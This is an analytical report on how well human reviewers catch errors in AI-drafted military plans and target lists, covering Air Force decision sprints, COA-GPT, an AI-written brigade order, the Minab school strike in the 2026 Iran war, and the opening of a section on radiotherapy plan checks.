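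Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that with the software his team could finish five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. That is about ten minutes per task, including any checking the crew did.

Extra output can offset some of the safety gained from better drafts. With the figures in the table, a crew that completes one task an hour with 13% flawed options makes about one flawed decision every eight hours. A crew that completes six an hour with the best tool makes about one every seven hours. The second crew does six times as much work with a similar number of errors, which is an improvement, but it doesn't make fewer flawed decisions per day.

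Linking tools can also compound errors. If each of three tools is 90% valid, and a flaw at any stage spoils the final option, only 73% of the final options are valid. Three tools at 97% would give 91%. The real figure could be higher because a later tool might correct an earlier mistake, but the Air Force has not published validity scores for MASH. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that the analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions.

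Another sprint followed in July. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Call 02 DASH* (2026) asked for tools to help position and sustain forces. Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) described the teams' task as automating target recommendations and generating courses of action.

The scenarios had become more realistic. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the organisers changed the rules of engagement while crews were working. An option could therefore be lawful when the software drafted it but unlawful by the time somebody approved it, so reviewers would have to check it against the current rules just before acting. The Air Force also gave crews ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which makes it harder to score options as valid or invalid. Crews and developers could see measurements of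 their decision process after each trial, but the official account gives no figures on the options' validity or on the errors that crews caught.

### Whether crews caught the bad options

The published results do not show how well crews caught bad options in any of these rounds. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025) listed the questions that DASH-2 should answer: how many decision opportunities crews recognised or missed, how quickly people and software decided together, how accurate those decisions were and how confident the operators felt. Even a full answer to the accuracy question would not show how often crews caught bad options, because an accurate joint decision could come from a good draft, a good check or both.

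The crews did some checking. In MASH, the Air Force asked them to look for weaknesses in the software's reasoning and report any they found to developers sitting behind them. In DASH-3, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen called some of the software's options "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point, which suggests that people could see what was missing. But crews helping to improve a prototype have a good reason to look for faults, and a crew using a finished product in its third hour of combat may look less closely.

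Nguyen also said working with the tools had increased her trust in them, and Henley presents growing trust as one of DASH-3's successes. More trust was sensible if the tools were as good as the best one. But nobody has published data on whether crews trusted the valid options more than the flawed ones. In the experiment with everyday errands, users trusted flawed and sound plans almost equally.

Crews might also struggle to recognise a valid option in someone else's draft, since only 48% of their own options were valid when they worked on unfamiliar problems under pressure. But recognising a good option may be easier than inventing one, so their reviews could be much better than their drafts. The Air Force could test this by putting an infrared weapon on the shortlist on a cloudy day and counting how many crews choose it.

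## Military staffs drafting orders and plans with language models

Crews in the DASH experiments judged options for a single target or problem. A headquarters also writes much longer documents, such as a campaign plan for a region or an order for a brigade of several thousand soldiers, and American staffs now draft some of these with language models. Several officers have described errors they found in the drafts, but no headquarters appears to have published the share of errors its staff caught.

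### Thunderforge and the 36% claim

In early 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, hired Scale AI to build a planning system called Thunderforge. Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, which run US operations in those regions, were to receive it first. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, the military wanted software that could summarise large volumes of information, draft plans and orders, war-game courses of action and compare their risks. The same system would therefore write a plan and run one of the main checks on it. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that Indo-Pacific Command planned to try Thunderforge in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, in which staff face a simulated enemy.

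The best-known figure for the time saved comes from marketing. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for an e-book, promises to cut "strategic and operational planning time by 36%". *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary that covers the same e-book, makes the narrower claim that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster and their work was at least as good as that of control groups. It credits the test to an unnamed "leading defense research organization".

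Mission analysis is only the first part of planning. If it takes a quarter of a staff's planning time, cutting that time by 36% shortens the whole process by 9%. Until the tester publishes the study, outsiders can't tell who judged the quality or whether the saving accounts for the time spent checking.

DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* reported broader claims that two senior commanders made in June 2026. General Randall Reed heads Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment around the world, and Admiral Richard Correll heads Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear arsenal. Reed said AI let his staff give Correll transport options sooner, so that Correll could develop his own options faster. Correll said Strategic Command would keep a human in the loop for decisions about nuclear forces. Neither described how the staffs check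 the options. Checking matters more when one headquarters builds on another's work, because a wrong assumption about aircraft or ports in Reed's options could pass into Correll's plan, and fewer people at Strategic Command would know enough about transport to notice it.

### COA-GPT and what its game measured

The Army's research laboratory has published more detail about a tool that writes the course of action itself. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) prompted a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with short extracts from military doctrine, a mission, a description of the terrain and a list of all friendly and enemy units and their positions. Within seconds, the model wrote a course of action with a name, a summary of the strategy and one command for each friendly unit. A person could then ask for changes in ordinary language, and the model would revise the plan.

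The instructions also required the model to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the others. NATO staffs use much the same criteria to decide whether to keep a sketched plan. But here the model assesses plans it drafted itself, so a reviewer who reads that a plan is feasible has only the model's own assessment to rely on.

Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of the computer game *StarCraft II*. A force of 16 units had to cross a river by several bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and take an objective. They generated five plans for each version of the tool and ran each plan ten times. A plan earned ten points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for each friendly unit that retreated over a bridge or was destroyed.

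The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4% less than a human expert playing the same scenario. That is a good result, because the expert could redirect units throughout the battle, while COA-GPT's units followed a single command from the start. But COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the expert or the earlier AI methods did, and Goecks and Waytowich thought the same restriction might be the reason.

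The score could hide such losses. Suppose all 16 units cross once. A plan that destroys the whole enemy force but loses eight units gets 250 points, and so does a plan that destroys nine enemy units and loses none. A commander would hardly consider these equally good. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) criticises COA-GPT as part of a wider argument against judging plans by numbers. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, argues from history rather than from a test of the software. His main example is the American body count in Vietnam, which units inflated to please their superiors and which was a poor measure of the enemy's determination.

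The feedback rounds raised the average score and made the results more consistent, but the researchers used the same two corrections every time. The first told both aviation units to attack the enemy's aircraft, and the second sent the scout to one bridge and the ground forces towards the enemy's artillery. The experiment therefore tested whether the model could carry out a correction from someone who already knew what to change, not whether a commander reading the plan would have noticed the problem.

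In July 2026 the Army took COA-GPT to a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) said the tool could shorten planning "from days or hours to seconds" and that leaders could now show it what they wanted by drawing on a shared map. The article appeared while the experiment was still running and gave no results. It left for future work how such software changes a planning staff's responsibilities and which skills planners will need.

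### One brigade order, from speech to signature

During an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, officers in a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division devised the plan themselves and had a language model write it up. Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, who served on the brigade's staff, described the process for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. The brigade produced three full orders, each in about 23 hours.

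When an order arrived from the division, the next headquarters up, an AI tool picked out the tasks, limits and deadlines. Within an hour, the staff had sent its battalions a warning order, an early notice that lets them start preparing. A second tool drafted the mission analysis, though officers still had to judge the assumptions and risks.

The commander, the operations officer and the plans officer then worked out the course of action at a map, without asking AI for options. In the twelfth hour of one planning cycle, the plans officer put on a headset and talked through the plan for 20 minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Thirty minutes later, a model had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order in the Army's format.

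AI also drafted the timelines and the first versions of the tables that coordinate different units' actions. The brigade's executive officer had a tool write awkward questions for a staff meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early. The commander still made the decisions about risk and signed the orders.

The captains list the errors that AI made during planning. It gave units the wrong names, reversed phase lines (lines on the map used to coordinate an advance), added control measures that were not in the original order, and got movement times wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs, who each lead a part of the staff, caught these errors. The table puts them in the drafting row and adds hypothetical errors for the other stages.

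| Stage | Error a person could catch | What that person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| AI extracts tasks from the division's order | A task or deadline is missing | The whole order, as well as the extracted list |
| Officers choose the course of action | The ground is too soft for the vehicles | The terrain, the enemy and the brigade's own condition |
| Software transcribes the spoken plan | It mishears the name of a unit or place | What the plans officer meant |
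| AI drafts the order | Wrong units, reversed phase lines, invented control measures, wrong movement times | The division's order, the map and how fast each unit moves |
| AI updates the timeline and tables | One document changes and another does not | Which version is current |
| The commander signs | The order accepts a risk that the commander never discussed | What the commander intended |

The officers who checked the draft order could compare it with a plan that existed before the software wrote anything, which CADET's users could not do. An intelligence officer who had just heard the attack described from west to east could notice that the draft had reversed it. If COA-GPT had invented the attack, the officers would have had no earlier version to compare with the text.

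The captains credit training and discipline for catching the errors, but their list can contain only errors that somebody found. They do not count the errors, estimate how many got through or record how long the checking took. They note that their tools ran on an unclassified network with a reliable connection, which a brigade at war might not have. They argue that before a unit adopts AI, it needs a named checker for each type of document and one agreed current version of each document.

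### Tidy plans that leave out the choice

Some weaknesses in AI-drafted plans would remain even if every unit name and movement time were right. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, Denzel (2026) describes his work as a Marine planner at US Forces Japan. His team used Anthropic's Claude, through the military's Maven system, and other models for real campaign planning.

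The planners asked the models to define the roles of the headquarters, which has to keep forces ready, manage the alliance with Japan, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, often at the same time and under different authorities. The models produced many orderly accounts, but each worked only by putting one role above the others. Because each new version took little effort, the planners could compare many and see where each failed. They recommended that the commander accept three separate roles instead of forcing them into one structure.

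Denzel observed those failures himself. He argues more broadly that a coherent plan can hide the fact that nobody has decided what matters most. A plan might call for reassuring an ally, protecting shipping and keeping ships in reserve, with a sensible paragraph on each. If there are only enough ships for two of these, the plan doesn't show which one to drop. Someone checking it for false statements would find none. He says he has seen staffs treat such drafts as a substitute for a decision, though he gives no details. He wants staffs to show commanders where each machine-made version fails, so that the commander has to choose.

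Subjects missing from a plan are also hard to notice. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 exercise in which student Army strategists proposed American responses to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the students nor their AI tool mentioned Taiwan, and the lead facilitator pointed out the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent. That conclusion is too general to draw from one exercise with one model, and the students overlooked the same thing. But the exercise does show that asking the model again is a poor way to find what both it and the staff have missed.

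### What a staff loses when it stops drafting

Wilcox and Metcalf also watched a war game at the US Army War College later that month. A team asked an AI tool based on GPT-4o for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players realised this after 30 minutes, but one still defended it, saying "The machine said it was okay." The team corrected course late and nearly lost. The researchers call their evidence anecdotal, and it comes from a single team, but the players' behaviour resembles that of the pilots who returned to the computer's eastern route after seeing another.

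Wilcox and Metcalf's larger worry is that officers who receive a finished plan, like CADET's users, may not know the reasons behind it. Over several years, officers who seldom draft might also lose the skill to judge anyone's draft. Wilcox and Metcalf advise staffs to think about the problem before consulting the model, and to stop using it when they no longer understand the plan.

An experiment at the Army's staff college, described in Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), shows how much drafting a staff could hand over to AI. Fourteen students analysed a mission by hand in about five hours. Two students did it with AI in two hours, cutting the work from about 70 person-hours to four. The organisers, Thad Weist and Skyler Kepley, judged the AI briefing 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% if they left out slides that depended on maps and diagrams. They thought some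 of the AI briefing's text was clearer than the human version.

The AI briefing had no risk assessment because no one had asked for one in the instructions. A simple checklist would catch that omission, but other errors would be harder to find. The AI agent that assembled the briefing worked only from the other agents' summaries and had no access to the original documents, so if an earlier agent had misread the division's order, the last one had nothing to compare it with. Of the two hours, one was spent setting up the agents and one generating the products, with no separate time for checking. Fourteen people had worked through the mission in the first group, and two in the second.

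Weist and Kepley take the worry about lost skills seriously but argue that AI can free officers from routine writing for harder thinking. The Fort Polk captains make a similar case, and their experience partly supports it, since putting paragraphs in the right order teaches an officer little about the enemy. But the captains would also hand over timelines, and movement times were among the things AI got wrong. An officer who builds a timeline by hand has to work out how long each unit needs to reach its position. Handing the timeline to AI removes that check unless someone repeats the calculation.

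*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes four planning exercises at the Marine Corps staff college in which a small number of students had access to a language model. Surveys and the vendor's usage data showed that students used it most during mission analysis and less later. They also used it more when working outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer said he was much keener to use it when he had to plan supplies or information operations.

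That is a sensible way to get basic knowledge quickly, but it means people relied on the model most where they were least able to check it. In the final exercise, many students worked in their own fields and found the model's answers redundant. Chapa and Cantu consider this underuse and recommend set points at which planners compare their own analysis with the model's. The comparison could also serve as a check on the model if the specialists write their analysis first, as some pilots in the diversion study did.

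The loss of skill is still mostly a prediction, partly because many staffs have automated so little. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) says that Pentagon staff officers do essentially the same work as in 1996 or 1956, such as making charts, writing papers and giving briefings. He bases this on his experience in these jobs, not on a survey. He wants agencies to automate much of this work, but warns that automating too much would weaken their staffs' critical thinking and make it less clear who is accountable.

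### Whether the saved time goes into war-gaming

War-gaming is an obvious use for the time AI saves. Officers play out their plan, an opponent reacts, and they respond, which can reveal that the reserve is too far away or that two units need the same road. But testing three courses of action against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous responses takes six games. At a hypothetical two hours each, they would take 12 hours, more than half the 23 hours the Fort Polk brigade took to produce an entire order.

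AI can also shorten the wargames. In a November 2025 exercise at the US Army's staff college, students met to review and validate enemy reactions that AI had produced, according to Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*. According to the account in Small Wars Journal (2026), AI increased the exercise's throughput and helped novice planners apply doctrine more deeply. But people then have to check the AI-generated enemy moves too.

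A war game is a weaker check if the same model writes the plan and plays the enemy, because it may overlook the same move in both roles. An officer who plays the enemy without seeing the model's suggestions provides a more independent check, but still won't discover that a bridge has closed if both sides use the same outdated map.

There is little evidence of how staffs have used the time they saved. At Fort Polk, the model finished its draft around the thirteenth hour. If that order took the usual 23 hours, the staff had about ten hours left to check and improve it. The captains say AI gave them and their commander more time to understand the problem, picture the fight and weigh risks. They mention the executive officer's questions but no additional war games, and they give no breakdown of the hours. Some of the gain went to the battalions, which kept two-thirds of the available time for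 their own planning and could find errors in the order as they prepared to carry it out.

Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, said AI takes people off "non-value activities" so they can concentrate on work that needs a person (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). At the same event, Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence adviser, said automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today", although AI helps analysts search for information. Neither gave figures for how staffs now spend their time.

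Staffs may need some of the time AI saves them to find facts. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) examines how AI could help resupply artillery units and plan daily air operations, a planning process that now takes 72 hours. The large savings it describes are projections for software that does not yet exist. The paper found that the main obstacle was data, much of which individual units keep in slides and spreadsheets. A staff could war-game a resupply plan thoroughly and still be wrong about how many shells a battery has left.

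Commanders may also use the time they save to produce more plans. Reed spoke of generating options "faster and sooner", and Scale AI advertises that staffs can test more courses of action. If a brigade saves ten hours on an order and the division then asks for two alternatives, the brigade's officers could easily have less time to war-game each plan than before.

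## Target lists in the 2026 Iran war and the strike on the Minab school

At Fort Polk, officers could check an AI-drafted order against a plan they had just worked out themselves. Officers choosing targets for the US air campaign against Iran relied much more on records that other people had written, sometimes many years earlier. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles destroyed an elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US military databases still listed the building as part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base.

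The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike. The government has not formally accepted this finding, and the Pentagon had not published its full investigation by late September, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). Most of what the public knows therefore comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

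### How a building becomes a target

Each entry on a strike list is a small plan to hit a specific building with a specific weapon, based on the assumption that the building is what the record describes.

The records come from a Defense Intelligence Agency database of thousands of possible enemy locations. Each location has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its information current. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post, in *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), that responsibility for the Minab site probably lay with either the Defense Intelligence Agency or the intelligence staff of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. A former senior defence official told Lowell, in *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, that specialised analysts designate a building as a target years in advance,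 with several layers of oversight. The entry might then go unread until someone considers a strike.

When a strike becomes likely, officers nominate targets from the database, legal advisers review them, and a commander approves them, usually a three-star general or admiral, or someone more senior if the target is sensitive. According to Orenstein's legal analysis, *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), US doctrine divides this work into six phases, and the Minab error probably belongs to the second, target development. In that phase, officers must confirm that the target is a lawful military objective and that the information about it is current. They are supposed to check intelligence from all sources, not just accept the database label. Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the approving commander share this duty with the Defense Intelligence Agency, but a lawyer who relies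 on an outdated record will still think the site is a naval base.

Much of this work now runs through the Maven Smart System, decision-support software made by Palantir. It began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, describes the current version. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and drafts courses of action that include the weapon and the direction of attack. An officer can go from finding a target to ordering the strike within one program.

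In late 2024 Maven gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon has since begun to replace with other companies' models. Commanders can ask the system to list all targets of one type, such as missile batteries, and rank them by importance. According to Lowell's source, they can also rank targets by distance or by the probability of destroying them. Neither distance nor the probability of destruction depends on whether a building is still military, so a school labelled as a naval building would score as well on both as a real naval building in the same place.

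### The pace of the campaign

The Israeli army said that the US and Israeli militaries spent thousands of hours preparing target lists before the war. American planners had been collecting targets in Iran for decades and added hundreds of locations in the last few weeks, a person familiar with the planning told the Washington Post. It is unclear whether the school was one of those late additions. The list for the opening phase contained thousands of targets.

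Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, the twelfth day of the war, or about 460 a day. The White House put the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000, so the average fell to about 290 a day after that. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths, found that the United States and Israel hit more sites in the opening days than at the start of other recent US or Israeli campaigns, including the one in Gaza, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

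If properly checking one target takes two hours (a hypothetical figure), checking 460 targets a day takes 920 hours, or 115 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The US military could find that many people, and it brought in extra analysts to vet targets as the war went on. But targets struck on the first day had to be checked before the war began, and a person familiar with the process told the Post that the volume of data could have overwhelmed the staff.

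### How the error survived until the strike

The school building was once part of the naval base next to it. The Post analyzed satellite images and found that a wall had separated the two since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth from 2017. An analyst who compared a recent image with one from 2013 could have seen that the site had changed.

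A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the finding had not spread far enough among intelligence agencies and military staffs. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes a similar CNN account from July, in which one source said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes but the findings never reached the targeting database. Chennamkulath summarises a September account by Bloomberg, in which analysts also saw the changes but the main database stayed the same. All three accounts may describe the same finding, but nobody has publicly confirmed this.

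The evacuation planner in the opening example had to call the highway department to learn that the bridge was closed. In the Minab case, the US government already had the correct information, but the people building the target list didn't have it.

Three sources told CNN that senior officers had received messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Reed (2026) in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*. The alerts were part of the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab. Two of the sources said that commanders had bypassed the warnings for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war. Cohen writes in a later CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the sources believed this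 decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

As CNN's sources describe them, the warnings were about the age of the information and did not identify any building as a school. This makes them easier to ignore. Suppose that 2,000 entries carry such a warning and that 1% of those buildings have become civilian. Ignoring any one warning will almost certainly do no harm, but a commander who ignores all 2,000 should expect to put about 20 civilian buildings on the strike list.

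With the same hypothetical figures, a two-hour check of every old entry would take 50 analysts ten working days. A commander about to start a war might well refuse to wait that long. But looking at a recent satellite image of each site for ten minutes would take the same analysts less than one day. They would miss a school that looked like any other building, but the one in Minab had a wall, its own entrances and a playground.

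On the morning of the strike, Central Command officers had target coordinates they had made from the outdated data, according to The New York Times. Accounts differ on what they thought was there. One person told the Post the building was on the list as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Cohen's sources said the military believed the site was a naval base.

The first bombs fell on Tehran at about 9:40. Teachers in Minab started calling parents to collect their children, and some parents were waiting at the school when it was hit. Witnesses quoted by Airwars (2026) put the first missile at around 11:15 and the second less than a minute later, although the provincial governor said about 10:45. If the witnesses are right about the interval, no one had time to reconsider the target between the two missiles.

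Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Airwars identified 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and gives 168 as its upper estimate. In April, the Minab prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to a final 156, including a six-month-old fetus. In March, the Post cited Iranian state media for a toll of at least 175. Cohen cites the same media for a toll of 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. Cohen's count may come from a misreading of the 168 figure, which other reports give as the total for children and adults together.

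### What the military learned afterwards

According to Cohen's sources, the first two stages of the usual damage assessment were complete within a week and indicated that the United States had hit the school. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which Defense Intelligence Agency analysts normally review all the relevant images and intelligence. Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators, although commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used that information.

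A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage because the first review had already shown that the incident needed a thorough inquiry by people outside Central Command. The investigators submitted their findings in April. The official said Central Command then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. That may be a good reason to delay a public report, but it is a weaker reason to withhold practical lessons from officers who were approving strikes every day.

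### Old data, haste, staff cuts and AI

Nearly every account includes the outdated record, and it was probably a necessary cause. If the main database had listed a school, the building would be unlikely to have passed a legal review as part of a naval base. But outdated records are common. The Post quotes a defence official who said analysts work from datasets going back years and may not notice or document changes on the ground. A military that relies on such records has to expect errors and look for them before it strikes.

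Nobody looked because the campaign was rushed. Three people who know the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting because of the campaign's speed and scale, which fits CNN's later account of the bypassed warnings. Commanders had a military reason to hurry, since a large opening attack reduces the enemy's ability to strike back. But a building on an old base does not move, so they could have attacked the targets with recent intelligence first and left the others until analysts had looked at new images, though this would have made the opening attack smaller.

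The evidence on staff cuts is more mixed. In 2022 the Pentagon started a programme to reduce civilian deaths, which included mapping where civilians were before an attack. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told her that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. Wes Bryant, who worked in the programme's main office, told the Associated Press that the cuts had stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists, which name protected sites such as schools and hospitals.

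But Bryant also said the lists were already known to be out of date while he worked there, and years before the cuts, the analyst's finding had failed to reach the target developers. The cuts removed one team that might have found the school in time, but the record was already wrong, and it is impossible to know whether that team would have checked Minab before the war.

Officials have given conflicting accounts of AI's part in the error. Klare notes that in March, some told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime". Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own sources. Klare also describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. According to Chennamkulath's summary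 of the Bloomberg report, officials familiar with the full investigation said it had found heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, along with outdated intelligence, a wrong classification and compressed timelines.

These accounts are compatible if people caused the wrong label and software carried it onto the strike list. Orenstein argues that if Maven reused old labels without verifying them, AI did not create the error but may have made it look like the result of careful analysis. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify existing failures without producing the faulty intelligence.

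Software could also amplify errors by helping officers get through more of the list, even if it made no mistakes itself. As in the DASH experiments, more output at the same error rate means more errors. It is hard to say how much Maven had this effect in Iran, because the supply of missiles and aircraft also limits how many targets a military can hit. No public evidence shows that a language model suggested the school.

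In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, stated the Pentagon's position that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". As far as anyone outside the military can tell, people did approve the strike on the school. Their approval gave little protection because they had the wrong information. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also said that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

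No one has published how long any reviewer spent on the Minab target, but there are reports of review times in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and the news site Local Call described Lavender, an AI system that marked people as suspected militants. Their sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If their account is accurate, this check could catch a woman marked by mistake but almost no other error. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

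### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

A former senior defence official cautioned the Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI had anything to do with the Minab strike, and said it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade can be used to test whether the same kind of error could have happened without AI.

In May of that year, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the embassy and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms procurement office a few hundred metres away. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the mistake to a House committee that July. An officer had the street address of the arms office but not its exact position. He estimated the position on a map from the numbering of buildings on nearby streets, and arrived at the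 embassy's position instead.

The military had several chances to catch the error. Reviewers looked for embassies and other protected buildings near the target, but their databases still listed the Chinese embassy at the address it had left in 1996. Orenstein also mentions the outdated map. Another check compared the target's coordinates with a database entry that relied on the same wrong estimate. Tenet called this circular, since the two were bound to agree.

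American diplomats who had served in Belgrade knew the Chinese embassy had moved, but nobody consulted them. An intelligence officer who doubted the location telephoned colleagues before the attack but failed to stop it. China rejected the American explanation that the bombing was a mistake.

The 1999 embassy bombing is strong evidence that a military can make this kind of error without AI, but it can't show whether AI makes such errors more or less frequent. In one respect, the reviewers in 1999 were worse off than those in 2026, because nothing in their databases indicated that the embassy's address was out of date. Before the Minab strike, people reportedly went ahead despite a software warning that the records were old.

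Both cases show why adding reviewers may help very little. Reviewers who all consult the same wrong record will all miss the error, however carefully they read, just as the agencies did when they relied on the same oil spill models. The table shows how this applies to the school.

| Check | Where its information comes from | Could it have caught the school? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | The target record | Not while the record described a military base |
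| Ranking by distance or chance of destruction | The target record and weapon data | No |
| No-strike list | A separate list of protected sites | Only if somebody had added the school |
| Warning about age | The date of the record | It could show that the record was old, but not that it was wrong |
| Recent satellite image | A new picture of the site | Very likely, from the wall, entrances and playground |
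| Public maps | People outside the military | Probably |

An independent check can be quick and use public sources. Orenstein notes that commercial satellite images and public mapping data both reflected the school's conversion. A junior analyst with internet access might have caught an error that a general and a team of lawyers could not catch from the file alone. Public sources can also be wrong, and an enemy could plant a false school on a map to protect a missile site. A conflict between the map and the database should therefore prompt an investigation, not settle the matter by itself.

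### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military also uses more public information about civilian activity near targets. Staff must follow stricter procedures to review and update planned targets before a commander authorises a strike.

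These changes address the right problem. A flag that the database lists a barracks where a recent image shows a playground is much more useful than a warning that a record is old, because it gives a reviewer a specific question about a specific building. It also draws on information from outside the record. A program that applied only fixed rules to the record could find a missing date or an overdue review, but it could not detect the playground.

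Suppose that 100 of 10,000 entries have become civilian, and that the software flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It would raise 1,080 flags, of which 90 would be right. Analysts would have about a tenth as many entries to check, which could make a two-hour check of each one feasible. But 11 of every 12 flags would be false alarms, so after a week reviewers might start dismissing flags too quickly. Ten civilian buildings would have no flag, and some officers might take the lack of a flag as proof that a target was safe to strike. Central Command could measure both problems by adding a few known civilian buildings to practice lists and counting how many the software flags and how many the reviewers then remove.

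A better flag also does little good if a commander can bypass it as easily as the old warnings. It is unclear whether commanders still can. Central Command could require an analyst to resolve each flag before the target goes onto a strike list, or require the commander to give a written reason for every exception. Either rule would sometimes delay an urgent strike. Delay would do little harm for fixed targets like the one in Minab, and a commander could still make exceptions for a missile launcher that was about to move.

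The law currently gives commanders only limited reason to heed general warnings. In March, before CNN reported on the warnings, Orenstein wrote that commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible under international law without evidence that someone had specifically warned them about the misclassified building. A message that thousands of records are old may not meet that standard. He thought a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law was more realistic, because prosecutors would only have to show that a particular person had a duty to verify the target and neglected it. Proving this is still difficult when several offices share the duty.

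Maven also cannot correct the military's main intelligence databases. If it flags a former barracks as a school and an analyst removes the building from that day's list, the record stays wrong until the responsible agency changes it. A year later, another headquarters could use that record to put the building on a new target list, perhaps with different software. The analyst who recognised the Minab school years before the war had already done the hard part of the check, but someone still had to make sure the correction reached the database.

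## Radiotherapy: how many planted errors plan checkers catch

Reporters have described one wrong target that got past the reviewers in the Iran war, but nobody has published how many wrong targets the reviewers caught. Calculating a catch rate requires knowing how many errors were caught and how many were missed. Radiotherapy researchers have measured catch rates by planting errors in treatment plans and asking professionals to review them. A treatment plan resembles a staff plan in that it has many parts that depend on each other, software increasingly drafts it, and a second expert checks it before anyone acts on it.

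### What the plan specifies and what the physicist checks

A radiation oncologist prescribes a dose and outlines the tumour on a CT scan. A planner then works out how to deliver that dose while sparing nearby organs. The plan specifies the energy, angle and shape of each beam, the dose per session, and the isocentre, the point in the body where the beams cross. *Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning* cites an estimate of about 270 steps between the first consultation and treatment, around 100 of them in planning.

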